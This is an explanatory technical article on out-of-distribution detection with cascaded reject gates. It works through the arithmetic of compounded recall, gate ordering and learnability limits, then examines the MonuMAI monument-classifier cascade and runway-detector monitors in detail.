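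Nobody can apply the best rule exactly, because it requires knowing how common each picture is among outsiders that have not arrived yet. Narasimhan and colleagues use an existing OOD score in place of this unknown quantity and combine it with the classifier's confidence. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, with outsiders making up half of the test images. They averaged the loss from errors over different rates of refusal, so lower is better. One such combination reduced the loss from 0.318 for confidence alone to 0.204 when the outsiders were photographs of house numbers, but raised it from 0.350 to 0.461 when they were textures. They prove that the errors in the two estimates limit how far the loss can exceed that of the best rule, so the rule's optimality helps little when the OOD score is bad at detecting the outsiders that actually turn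 up.

### How losses compound

A cascade spreads the decision to refuse over several gates, and a known-breed picture has to get past all of them. A gate's recall on known breeds is the share of those pictures that it passes, or 1 minus its false-positive rate. (This is not the same as its recall on outsiders.) For a cascade of four gates, the end-to-end recall on known breeds is

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄

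where *r*₂ is the second gate's recall on the pictures that the first gate passed, *r*₃ is the third gate's recall on the pictures that the first two passed, and so on. If each is 95%, then of 1,000 known-breed pictures 950 get past the first gate, about 903 past the second, 857 past the third and 815 past the last. The cascade keeps about 81%. To keep 95% overall, each of the four gates would have to keep about 98.7%.

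The formula is exact only because each gate's recall is measured on the pictures that passed the earlier gates. Developers often test every gate on the same full set of pictures instead. If four gates each keep 95% of a set of 1,000 pictures, the cascade could keep anywhere from 80% of the set, if the gates reject 200 different pictures, to 95%, if they all reject the same 50. Multiplying the four recalls, which assumes independent errors, gives 81%, close to the worst case.

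In practice, the gates' errors tend to overlap, because a blurred picture is hard for every gate. If 10% of known-breed pictures are blurred, and each gate passes 60% of the blurred ones and 98.9% of the sharp ones, each gate still has a recall of 95% on the full set. If the gates' errors are otherwise independent, the four-gate cascade passes about 96% of sharp pictures but only 13% of blurred ones (0.6⁴), for an end-to-end recall of about 87%. That is better than the 81% expected from fully independent errors, but a user whose scratched lens blurs every picture will rarely get an answer.

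Passing rates also multiply for outsiders, which is why a system uses several gates. If two gates each pass 20% of outsiders and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. For outsiders, overlap between the gates' errors is harmful because it raises that share. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure called double fault, the share of cases that all classifiers in a group get wrong, and compares it to every backup failing on the same input. The paper advises keeping double fault low when combining classifiers. If 15 of 100 outsiders get past both gates, the double fault on outsiders is 15%, and the cascade accepts 15% instead of 4%, even though each gate alone still passes 20%. Two gates built on the same network or trained on the same pictures are likely to share mistakes in this way.

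In a cascade, Khokhar and colleagues' advice applies only to inputs from outside the domain. A picture of a known breed is lost if any one gate wrongly rejects it, so the operators would rather have the gates wrongly reject the same pictures than different ones.

Outsiders also differ in how many gates can be expected to stop them. A picture of a car that gets past the animal gate still has to pass the canine, dog and breed gates. An unlisted breed is a dog, a canine and an animal, so the earlier gates should all pass it, and only the breed gate is there to reject it. Adding more gates near the start of the cascade would wrongly reject some pictures of known breeds and would stop pictures of unlisted breeds only occasionally, by mistake.

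### What the order of the gates changes

If the gates are fixed, their order does not affect which pictures the app answers. The cascade accepts the pictures that every gate would pass, and this intersection is the same in any order. Reordering changes each gate's recall on the pictures that earlier gates passed, but the product of these recalls stays the same.

A gate is "fixed" if it gives the same result for a picture wherever it is in the sequence. A gate may not be fixed if the developers set its threshold using the pictures that passed the earlier gates, or retrain it for a new position. Its result may also change if an earlier gate alters the picture, for example by cropping it to the dog.

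Order does affect computing time, because a picture that one gate rejects never reaches the next. Suppose gate A takes 2 milliseconds and rejects 10% of pictures, while gate B takes 40 milliseconds and rejects 50%. With A first, the average is 2 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 milliseconds per picture. With B first, it is 40 + 0.5 × 2 = 41. For any two gates, it is faster to start with the one that has the lower ratio of time to rejection rate, which here is 20 for A and 80 for B. If A rejected only 1% of pictures, its ratio would be 200 and B should go first, even though B takes twenty times as long.

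The order also determines which gate the log records as rejecting a picture that would fail both. Suppose that of 100 rejected pictures, 40 would fail only the animal gate, 30 only the breed gate and 30 both. If the animal gate comes first, the log shows 70 rejections there and 30 at the breed gate. If the breed gate comes first, the log shows 60 there and 40 at the animal gate. The rejected pictures are the same in both cases, but someone reading the first log might conclude that users mostly send things that aren't animals, and someone reading the second that the app needs more breeds.

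If operators tried to avoid this by running every gate on every picture and recording all the verdicts, many of the verdicts would be meaningless. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues train the inner gates of their cascade on the assumption that the earlier gates have already removed the inputs they should. A dog gate built this way learns to separate dogs from wolves, foxes and other canines, and its training data contains no cars. It must still assign a car to one of its two classes, so it has the same defect as the closed-set breed classifier. A verdict of "dog" is therefore not evidence of a dog, and a verdict of "other canine" rejects the car correctly but records the wrong reason.

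The same problem affects estimates of how many outsiders get through. Suppose the first gate passes 50 out of 1,000 handwritten digits. Tests on dogs and wolves may show that the dog gate passes 5% of wolves, but the developers cannot tell from those tests whether it would pass 2 of the 50 digits or 45. Applying the 5% rate to those digits would give an estimate of 2 or 3, without evidence that the rate for wolves holds for digits. The developers can find out by running the dog gate on digits that passed the earlier gates, and they can add such digits to its training pictures as examples to reject.

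A logged rejection is most informative when the picture has passed the earlier gates correctly. If the gates run from broad to narrow, a picture of a wolf reaches the dog gate only after earlier gates have classified it as a photograph of a canine, so "not a dog" is a sensible description. If the dog gate came first, the sequence would accept the same pictures, but that gate's log would fill with rejected pictures of cars and other unrelated objects.

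### Why the gates form a chain

Breaking a decision among several classes into a series of two-way decisions predates OOD cascades. In 2004, Frank and Kramer studied one form of it, nested dichotomies, which split the classes into two groups and keep splitting each group until every group holds one class. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues describe this as a binary tree with a separate classifier at each split. With *k* classes there are always *k* − 1 splits, because the classes start in one group, end in *k* groups, and each split adds one.

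The tree also gives each class a probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities along the path to it. If a picture has a 90% chance of showing an animal, and an 80% chance of showing a canine if it shows an animal, then it has a 72% chance of showing a canine. A different tree would split the classes differently, and classifiers trained on those splits would generally give a different probability.

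The number of trees to choose from grows very quickly with the number of classes. With two classes there is only one tree. A third class can join it beside either class or beside the pair, which gives three possible trees. Each further class can join beside any single class or existing group, so a fourth has 5 possible places and a fifth has 7. For *k* classes, the number of trees is (2*k* − 3)!!, where the double exclamation mark means the product of every second number from 2*k* − 3 down to 1. Four classes give 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 trees, and ten classes give more than 34 million. For fifty dog breeds, the number is about 3 followed by 76 zeros.

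Nested dichotomies are less popular than other ways of splitting up a problem because their performance depends heavily on the tree, and there is usually no obvious reason to prefer one. Methods for choosing a tree include picking at random, favouring balanced trees and selecting by performance. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues avoid choosing a tree by treating each kind of outsider as a class. The dog app would have six classes: the five kinds of picture its gates are meant to reject, and dogs of known breeds.

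Six classes need five gates, which can be arranged in 945 different trees. Known breeds are dogs, dogs are canines, canines are animals, and the app receives animals as photographs. Each group is contained in the next, so the developers can remove the outermost remaining class at each gate until only the known breeds are left. This produces a single tree whose splits people already have words for. Another tree might begin by separating digits and wolves from cars and beagles, which would be a strange distinction for a classifier to learn.

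Developers could add a mammal gate between the animal and canine gates, or leave out the canine gate, but each extra gate wrongly rejects some pictures of known breeds. An order that makes sense to people may not be the most accurate. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues don't test this, because they compare their cascade with the monument app's original pipeline rather than with other trees.

### How the OOD share changes the result

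The users of the dog app see only the answers, so they care about how many of those answers concern pictures of known breeds. This is the precision of accepted inputs. Let *R* be the cascade's recall on known breeds, *F* its false-acceptance rate (the share of outsiders that it accepts) and π the OOD share. Then

precision = (1 − π) × *R* / [(1 − π) × *R* + π × *F*]

The top line is the share of all inputs that are known breeds and get an answer. The bottom line adds the outsiders that get one. Here are invented results for the same cascade, with *R* = 81% and *F* = 5%, when 1,000 pictures arrive:

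| | 10% outsiders | 80% outsiders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Known-breed pictures accepted | 729 | 162 |
| Outsiders accepted | 5 | 40 |
| Precision of accepted inputs | 99.3% | 80.2% |

In the stream with 80% outsiders, 1 in 5 answers is about an outsider, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in the other stream. To reach 99% precision there, the cascade would have to lower its false-acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.2% without rejecting more images of known breeds.

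The value of another gate also depends on the share of outsiders. Suppose the developers add one that passes 95% of the remaining known-breed pictures and 20% of the remaining outsiders. When outsiders make up 80% of the stream, the gate removes 32 of them and loses 8 known-breed pictures, and precision rises to about 95%. When they make up 10%, it removes 4 and loses about 36. Under the penalties used for Chow's rule, the gate avoids 320 points and adds 16 in the first stream, but avoids 40 and adds 72 in the second, assuming the classifier would have named the lost dogs correctly.

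The false-acceptance rate is an average over the outsiders that arrive, so it can change with their mix even when the OOD share stays the same. If the cascade accepts 0.1% of digits and 20% of unlisted breeds, the rate is about 2% when one outsider in ten is an unlisted breed and the rest are digits, and about 10% when half are unlisted breeds. Using the formula therefore requires both the share and the mix. Estimating the share in operation is a separate problem.

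### When no detector can be guaranteed

All these calculations take a gate's error rates as given. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any training method could guarantee low error rates. The method trains only on labelled pictures of known classes. "Learnable" means that, with enough training pictures, the resulting detector performs arbitrarily close to the best one available, whatever outsiders then arrive.

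If there are no limits on what the outsiders can be, no method qualifies. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same picture could show either a known breed or an outsider. Suppose a quarter of known-breed pictures look exactly like a quarter of the outsiders, perhaps because they are too blurred to tell a listed breed from an unlisted relative. Suppose also that a detector gets all the other pictures right. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting the ambiguous pictures causes errors on 2.5% of all inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 22.5%. If 90% are OOD, these figures are reversed. The training pictures contain no information about the OOD share, so no method can choose correctly in both cases.

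*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, shows that overlap between outsiders and known pictures rules out a guarantee even for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of outsiders. Different groups of outsiders may overlap with different known pictures, so the best ranking against one group may not be the best against another.

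Removing the overlap isn't enough either. Any finite set of training pictures has gaps between the examples, and a new picture in a gap could be an unusual member of a known breed or an outsider. Fang and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs, such as neural networks of a fixed size working on continuous data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, drop the limit on complexity and let the method keep adding training pictures for as long as it needs. They still find no guarantee, which disproves a conjecture in the earlier work.

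The guarantees return when something rules out outsiders in the gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish a weaker form, in which the method eventually has enough pictures but nobody can say in advance how many, from a stronger one with a number fixed beforehand:

| What developers may assume | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Known pictures and outsiders do not overlap | No | No |
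| They are at least some fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the known pictures lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two groups is smoothly distributed | Yes | Yes, if the known pictures lie in a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the known pictures fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) with a continuous density | Yes | No |

Under the distance condition, no outsider can be within a distance τ of a known picture. The detector can therefore accept everything within τ of a training example and reject everything else, without ever accepting an outsider. At first it rejects many known-breed pictures that fall in the gaps between training examples, but the gaps close as more examples come in. Smoothness works similarly. If beagle pictures of a certain kind are reasonably common, slightly different ones must be possible too, so the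 pictures right next to them can't be outsiders.

The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. A region that is ten times τ across contains about 100 cells of width τ in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty, and image models commonly represent a picture in hundreds of dimensions. Fang and colleagues also obtain a guarantee when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital pictures meet the first condition because each pixel has a limited number of possible values. But the guarantee concerns what happens as the training set grows without limit, so the dog app's developers can't use it to work out how many photographs to collect.

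Fang and colleagues connect the distance condition with far-OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits sent to a classifier of photographs. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with the known classes, and Fang and colleagues leave open what can be guaranteed for them. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors still do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmark data may happen to have convenient properties, such as a clear gap.

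Unlabelled pictures from the running app may not supply the missing knowledge about outsiders. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) contains a proof based on two situations that produce exactly the same unlabelled data. In one, the known pictures have drifted and now look more foreign, as might happen in the dog app if a new phone blurred beagles. In the other, outsiders have arrived that look like the most foreign of the known pictures, as might happen if a breed that resembles blurred beagles became fashionable. No method can tell the two situations apart from the pictures alone, so any method guaranteed to adapt and still catch all the outsiders needs labels or some further assumption. A person can resolve the ambiguity by labelling the ambiguous pictures. The proof uses outsiders chosen to be as confusing as possible, and according to the paper, those in its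 own benchmarks are much easier to tell apart from known pictures.

These difficulties affect some gates in a cascade more than others. The first gate of the dog app has to reject digits and medical scans, which are probably well separated from colour photographs. But the gate's own features also have to separate them, and a network can lose that distinction. The features of the detector that Li and colleagues tested on dogs, for example, barely distinguished dogs from cats. For the middle gates, developers can collect examples of both what to accept and what to reject, such as dogs and other canines. The task is then ordinary classification, and the usual guarantees hold as long as the canines that arrive resemble those in the training set.

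The last gate has to catch the unlisted breeds, which are closest to the known ones and may overlap with them. Developers can train the model on examples of unlisted breeds, a method called outlier exposure, but the examples won't include breeds that nobody thought of. They can still test the gate by withholding a class from training so that it is unknown to the model when it appears in the test, a common method that Khokhar and colleagues describe. If the developers withhold ten breeds and the gate reliably catches nine, they have learned something about unlisted breeds that resemble those ten, but little about a breed that looks like a beagle.

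## A case report: four gates in front of a monument classifier

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues built a cascade with the same structure as the one in the invented dog app, but for a real app, MonuMAI, and tested it partly on real uploads. MonuMAI is a free public app from the University of Granada and the Fundación Descubre, a science-outreach foundation. A user photographs a monument, and the app classifies its architectural style as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. More than 3,500 participants have sent in over 11,700 photographs.

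### The app and its old filter

MonuMAI uses two neural networks (Lamas, Tabik and colleagues, 2020, *MonuMAI*). MonuNet, a small network suited to phones, picks the style from the whole picture. MonuMAI-KED, an object detector, draws boxes around architectural elements such as horseshoe arches and names them. The training data consist of 1,514 photographs of façades. Three experts marked 6,650 elements of fifteen kinds in them, according to the project's data page, DaSCI's *MonuMAI-Open Data*. The project chose pictures in which the monument is centred, fills most of the frame and shows its features clearly.

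On the App Store page for *MonuMAI*, Everyware Apps describes a suitable picture rather differently. It tells users to choose an architectural element around them and photograph it, which could easily produce a close-up of one arch. Many uploads fell outside the domain altogether. They showed sculptures and other artworks, ordinary buildings, monuments in styles that the app does not cover, or subjects unrelated to architecture.

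The original app already rejected any picture in which the detector found no architectural element, whatever style MonuNet had chosen. But the detector tends to detect elements in unrelated patterns, and one false detection is enough to let a picture through. For example, if the detector examined 300 regions, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false detection in each, about 26% of unrelated pictures would pass. The rule is also lenient towards monuments, because a real façade usually has several elements and the app accepts it even if the detector misses most of them.

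Other object detectors have a similar weakness. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) added images from other domains, without target objects, to the test data of several fine-tuned detectors. All the detectors did worse, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Staged fine-tuning combined with an ensemble inside the detector reduced the problem, so giving the detector's role to a cascade is not the only possible fix.

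MonuMAI's two networks can also produce conflicting results. MonuMAI (2020) gives one September 2020 photograph in its public gallery scores of 51% for Gothic, 39% for Hispanic-Muslim, 9% for Baroque and 1% for Renaissance. But the detector found a broken pediment and a round arch, each at 99%, and the app associates these with Baroque and Renaissance architecture. The old filter let such conflicts through because it required only one element.

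### Five worlds and four gates

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues sort all possible inputs into nested sets that they call worlds. For MonuMAI, the "near world" consists of colour photographs of real scenes, and everything else is in the "far world". Buildings are a subset of the near world, monuments of every style are a subset of buildings, and the "known world" is the subset of monuments in the four styles. Which world an image belongs to depends on the task. Handwritten digits are in MonuMAI's far world, but they would be the known world of a program that reads digits.

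Each gate separates one world from the next, in the chain of two-way decisions described earlier. To test the gates, the team collected 6,354 images by hand, mainly from MonuMAI's server, and added others from Wikimedia for variety. The paper also follows six of the test images through the cascade:

| Kind of image | Sample followed through the cascade | Gate meant to reject it | Images in the test set |
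|---|---|---|---:|
| Far world | A handwritten digit and a texture | Far-world gate | 1,550 |
| Photographs without a building | A non-building | Building gate | 1,518 |
| Buildings that are not monuments | An ordinary building | Monument gate | 1,467 |
| Monuments in other styles | A monument of unknown style | Style gate | 781 |
| Monuments in the four styles | A monument of known style | None | 1,038 |

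Only the known-style monument should get an answer. The samples make the design easy to follow, but one or two pictures of each kind are too few to estimate error rates.

For those, the team measured each gate separately and then the whole cascade. They count the images that a gate should pass as the positive class, so recall is the share of these images that it passes, and precision is the share of passed images that it should have passed.

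### The far-world gate

Nobody can collect a representative sample of the far world, because it has no limits. The near world is easier to approximate, and Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues used ImageNet for it. They chose an OOD detector for this gate rather than an ordinary two-class classifier.

The gate first uses a RegNet-Y-16GF network pretrained on ImageNet to turn each 384 by 384 pixel image into 3,024 numbers. A detector called AdaSCALE-A then applies scaling weights to these numbers and produces a score. The team chose AdaSCALE-A because it does very well on far-OOD images in the OpenOOD benchmark when ImageNet is the in-distribution data. It does slightly worse on near-OOD images, which the team accepts because later gates can still reject what it lets through.

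They set up the gate with a subset of ImageNet as examples to pass and two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and DTD (close-up textures), as examples to reject. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 score on validation images. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so it is low whenever either is low.

In the test, the gate passed 97.8% of near-world images and rejected 90.3% of far-world ones, with an AUROC of 0.960. The published accuracy and precision follow from these rates if the test consisted of the 1,518 photographs without buildings and the 1,550 far-world images. In that case, the gate wrongly rejected about 34 photographs and wrongly passed 151 far-world images, and the test contained no monuments. The share of known-style monuments that get past the gate, which matters most to MonuMAI's users, would then be unmeasured.

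The paper's examples of failures are textures, including some labelled "gauzy" and "interlaced". Repetitive, fine-grained patterns can have low-level statistics similar to those of photographs, and the team leaves them for the building gate to handle.

Digits and textures were used both to set up the gate and to test it, so the 90.3% partly measures how well the gate rejects kinds of image its designers had already shown it. It could do worse on screenshots or medical scans. The detector had also been tested on textures before, as far-OOD images in *AdaSCALE* (2025), the paper that introduced it. In that paper, AdaSCALE-A's AUROC on textures ranged from 0.853 to 0.962 across four networks, so an operator who knows only which detector is used can infer little about how it will perform on another network.

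### The building gate

The building gate is an ordinary two-class classifier. In *Establishing the Foundation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Monument Classification Through Nested Dichotomies*, Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2025) had already tried a building gate on its own and reported that it removed irrelevant images while keeping most monuments.

The version in the cascade is a small EfficientNetV2 image network trained on 50,000 pictures with buildings and 50,000 without. The pictures without buildings came from ImageNet. Those with buildings came mostly from Places365, a large collection of scenes, and partly from ImageNet. The network may therefore have learned differences between the two collections, such as how their photographs are framed, instead of some of the differences between buildings and other things.

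The gate has a recall of 98.0%, a precision of 88.8% and an AUROC of 0.977. Together with the published accuracy of 92.7%, these figures imply that it passes about 13% of pictures without a building, while it rejects only 2% of pictures with one. This suggests that the threshold favours keeping buildings, although Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues describe it as conservative and say that it "favours specificity", meaning the rejection of non-buildings.

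The images it wrongly accepted include a fountain, a group of statues and a drawing of a figure, which can resemble a façade in material or composition. It also rejected a few real buildings that were largely hidden, oddly framed or photographed from an extreme angle.

### The monument gate

No existing collection separates monuments from ordinary buildings, so the team assembled one from Wikimedia Commons, the media archive behind Wikipedia. A program searched categories about heritage and generic architecture, along with their subcategories, and collected images, titles and category names. Many results were off-topic, including interiors, maps, plans, drawings and close-ups. The team removed near-duplicates and images that were too small or oddly proportioned.

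They then filtered the rest with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers (vectors) so that a picture and a fitting description get similar vectors. They wrote several descriptions for each concept and compared every picture with all of them. They kept a picture if its best match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.25, a threshold they had tuned on a small set checked by people. Vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Taking the best of several matches makes it less likely that one badly worded description excludes a good picture.

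A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, learned the boundary from the result. On all 3,286 test images of buildings and monuments, its AUROC was 0.950 and its errors were fairly even:

| Kind of image | Correct decisions | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---:|---|
| Monuments in the four styles | 94.2% | 60 wrongly rejected |
| Monuments in other styles | 91.8% | 64 wrongly rejected |
| Ordinary buildings | 94.9% | 75 wrongly passed |

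The ordinary buildings that pass tend to have a monumental feature, such as a grand entrance, a symmetrical front or an unusual triangular shape. Complicated skylines also cause errors.

"Monument" here means whatever Wikimedia contributors filed under heritage and CLIP then confirmed. The earlier specification for such a gate would require an expert to rule on borderline cases, but none did. The method also treats close-ups as off-topic, so users who photograph a single element, as the App Store page suggests, may be more likely to have their pictures refused.

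### The style gate

The style gate is the MonuMAI classifier itself, retrained to be uncertain about monuments in unfamiliar styles. The Wikimedia collection supplied examples of these from around the world. This is outlier exposure, and the training procedure minimises the sum

*L*total = *L*known + 0.5 × *L*outlier

*L*known is the ordinary loss for naming styles. For one picture it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct style, so it is 0.05 at 95% and 0.69 at 50%. *L*outlier measures how far the model's four percentages for an unfamiliar monument are from 25% each. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, and with four styles it equals ln 4 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the percentages:

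*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one style 100%, and ln 4, or about 1.39, when it gives each of the four styles 25%. An answer of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of about 0.17. The answer for the gallery photograph, with Gothic at 51% and Hispanic-Muslim at 39%, has an entropy of about 0.97.

The factor of 0.5, which the paper calls λ, balances the two aims. Complete certainty about an unfamiliar monument adds 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, to the total, the same as the loss for a known monument whose correct style gets only 50%. A larger λ would train the model more strongly to be uncertain about unfamiliar styles, but would probably also lower its confidence in familiar ones.

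Once the app is running, the gate computes the entropy of the model's answer and rejects the picture if it is too high. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the entropy scores of known-style samples, so about 95% of those samples pass. In the test, only 81.2% of known-style monuments passed, with a precision of 78.5% and an AUROC of 0.966. The high AUROC suggests that the scores separate the two groups well and that much of the loss comes from the position of the threshold. The calibration pictures may have resembled the neat façades of the training set, while the test included ordinary users' photographs. If the calibration pictures were also used for training, their entropy would have been unusually low for that reason too, but the paper does not specify whether they were.

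The gate's typical errors involve styles close to the known ones, façades that mix several traditions, and poor or unusual views. Martínez Sevilla (2023), writing from the MonuMAI project in *TIC en red abiertas a la ciudadanía*, says that superimposed building phases, insensitive restorations and vague transitions make styles hard to identify even for experts. He adds that it is sometimes difficult to tell by eye where Andalusi Islamic architecture ends and Mudéjar begins. Hispanic-Muslim is on the app's list and Mudéjar is not, so this is an example of the overlap between known and unknown classes that, according to Fang and colleagues, rules out a guarantee.

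### The whole cascade against the old filter

The end-to-end test compares the cascade with the old filter. The last two rows convert the published rates into numbers of images:

| | Old filter | Cascade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 41.3% | 88.2% |
| Recall | 89.9% | 76.3% |
| F1 | 0.566 | 0.818 |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 94.2% |
| AUROC | 0.927 | 0.964 |
| Outsiders accepted, of 5,316 | about 1,330 | 106 to 124 |
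| Known-style monuments lost, of 1,038 | about 105 | about 247 |

The cascade accepts about 1,200 fewer outsiders and loses about 142 more monuments. Both differences are far too large to be sampling noise. Still, about one in eight of the images it accepts is an outsider, so the team slightly understates the problem when it calls such cases rare.

The number of accepted outsiders is a range because the cascade's published figures do not quite agree. Precision and recall imply 106, while accuracy and recall imply 124. All three figures would fit a test set with about 17% known-style monuments, but the stated counts give 16%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the general result.

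The accuracy figures need some care because 84% of the test images are outsiders. A useless program that rejected every image would be 83.7% accurate on this set, higher than the old filter's 77.5%.

Most of the lost monuments seem to be lost at the style gate. The monument gate passes 94.2% of known-style monuments and the style gate 81.2%. The product of these rates, 76.5%, is almost exactly the end-to-end recall. If the published recalls of the far-world and building gates also applied to monuments, and all errors were independent, the cascade would keep only 73.3%. The actual recall is higher, either because those two gates wrongly reject a smaller share of monuments than of the images in their own tests or because several gates reject the same difficult pictures. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues say the lost images are largely partial views, partly hidden monuments and unusual shots.

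If the style gate had passed 95% of known-style monuments, as its threshold was meant to ensure, the same multiplication would give a recall of about 89%, close to the old filter's. A looser threshold would also admit more outsiders, but the published tables do not include that number. The team points out that operators can adjust each gate's threshold according to how serious each kind of error is, and that disease-screening clinics, for example, often put recall first.

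### What happens when outsiders are rarer

The test set's 84% is not an estimate of what MonuMAI receives, because the team chose the images by hand. The following figures are arithmetic from the published rates, not measurements. The old filter accepted 24.9% of outsiders and lost 10.1% of known-style monuments. The cascade accepted about 2.0% of outsiders, on the lower count, and lost 23.8% of known-style monuments. If these rates and the mix of outsiders stay the same, 1,000 uploads would produce these errors:

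| | 84% outsiders | 37% outsiders | 10% outsiders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old filter: outsiders accepted | 210 | 92 | 25 |
| Old filter: monuments lost | 16 | 64 | 91 |
| Old filter: all errors | 226 | 156 | 116 |
| Cascade: outsiders accepted | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Cascade: monuments lost | 38 | 150 | 214 |
| Cascade: all errors | 55 | 157 | 216 |

Compared with the old filter, the cascade loses 13.7 more of every 100 known-style monuments but stops 23.0 more of every 100 outsiders. If π is the OOD share of inputs, the two effects balance when (1 − π) × 13.7 = π × 23.0, so π is about 37%, or about 38% using the higher count of accepted outsiders. Below that share, the old filter makes fewer errors overall.

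Accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a monument and accepting an outsider, which may not suit the operators. Under the dog app's scoring, where a wrong answer is penalised five times as heavily as refusing a known class, the cascade would be the better choice if outsiders made up more than about 11% of uploads. If rejecting a monument were twice as bad as accepting an outsider, the threshold would be about 54%. MonuMAI's operators could check whether their share of outsiders is above the threshold by labelling a random sample of recent uploads. A sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

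The cascade's benefit also depends on the mix of outsiders. Monuments in other styles have arches and columns too, so the old filter probably accepted many of them. If it accepted them as often as it accepted known-style monuments, they would account for about 700 of its 1,330 false acceptances. It would then be much better at refusing cars and digits than at refusing outsiders overall, and the cascade would improve on it less in an app whose users mostly sent obvious mistakes. The paper doesn't break the false acceptances down by kind, so this is a guess.

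### How strong the evidence is

The abstract claims a significant improvement over "traditional baselines", but the only end-to-end comparison is with MonuMAI's old filter. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the app was not explicitly designed for OOD detection. The cascade also had the benefit of the Wikimedia collection, a style network retrained on outsiders and 100,000 images for the building gate. Its advantage could come from the extra data, the four-gate structure or both.

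A fairer comparison would train a single detector on the same data. For example, the team could retrain the style network with outlier exposure on all four kinds of outsider, from digits to unfamiliar monuments, and apply one entropy threshold. If this detector matched the cascade's precision and recall, the separate gates would have added nothing to accuracy, though they might still help explain rejections.

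The comparison also uses only one threshold for the old filter. The published AUROC of 0.927 must have been calculated from a graded score, because a yes-or-no output with the published error rates would give about 0.82, the average of the filter's recall and the share of outsiders it rejects. A stricter threshold on that score would have raised the old filter's precision and lowered its recall. If its recall matched the cascade's, the precision gap would probably be smaller than the current 41% versus 88%.

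The gates' separate results cannot simply be chained, because their test sets had different mixes. The published figures imply that images that should pass made up about 49% of the far-world gate's test, 51% of the building gate's, 55% of the monument gate's and 18% of the style gate's. The monument gate's share matches the paper's stated counts. For the style gate, those counts (1,038 known-style monuments and 781 others) would give 57%, so its test contained either far fewer known-style monuments than the paper lists or many more other images. If the style gate's error rates were the same on the stated mix, its accuracy would be about 87% instead of the published 92.5%, while its precision would rise from 78.5% to about 96%.

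Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues also argue that the cascade is harder to attack, because an adversarial image has to get past several gates trained in different ways. That is plausible, but they report no experiment with adversarial images. An attacker who could query the whole cascade might look for one alteration that fools every gate. The gates are also more likely to make the same mistakes because the far-world and monument gates start from networks trained on ImageNet, and the building gate was trained partly on ImageNet pictures.

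The results also don't show how often the app names the right style. The end-to-end test counts a Gothic church as a success if the cascade accepts it, even if the app then calls it Baroque. Outlier exposure changed the style network and could have changed its accuracy on known styles. Without knowing that accuracy, nobody can calculate the residual hazard. Accepted outsiders alone make up 1.7% to 2.0% of all test inputs, and any misnamed monuments would add to the hazard.

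The team lists several limitations. Each gate needs a carefully curated dataset, which makes the method harder to transfer to other subjects or to maintain as the incoming pictures change. The thresholds need periodic recalibration. Badly degraded pictures, unusual viewpoints and borderline subjects still lead to rejections that may be unnecessary. The team notes that blurred, dark or tightly cropped pictures usually fail at the building or monument gate. A user who sends a blurred photograph of a Gothic church could therefore be told that it is not a building, when the useful advice would be to retake the picture.

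## Controlled experiments: what stacked filters catch and what they cost

The MonuMAI test did not show what each gate added or how often the app named the right style. Researchers can measure both by switching filters on and off over the same labelled images and counting the model's errors each time. Dario and colleagues did this on an aviation task with three filters, which they call monitors.

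### Three monitors for a runway detector

The task is to find the runway in an image taken during landing. The model, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, draws a box around the runway instead of choosing a label. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. The model is wrong on an image if it misses the runway or draws an incorrect box. Most applications require only 50%, so some of the errors are boxes in roughly the right place.

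The first monitor enforces the ODD by checking the aircraft's position and attitude. It rejects the image if any value is out of range, for example if the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or banked by more than 10 degrees. Only about 64% of the published training images met these rules. The written ODD also requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the monitor doesn't check those conditions because the images came without weather data.

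The OOD monitor then computes four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The team fitted a distribution to each property over the training images and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects any image that falls in the extremes on at least one property. It does not check what the image shows, so a car park with ordinary light, colour and edges would pass.

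The last monitor checks the values in the model's final layer. To build it, the team recorded these values for every correct detection in the training set, sorted the records into groups, and enclosed each group in a box, which sets a minimum and a maximum for each value. If a new detection falls outside all the boxes, the monitor rejects it as out of the model's scope.

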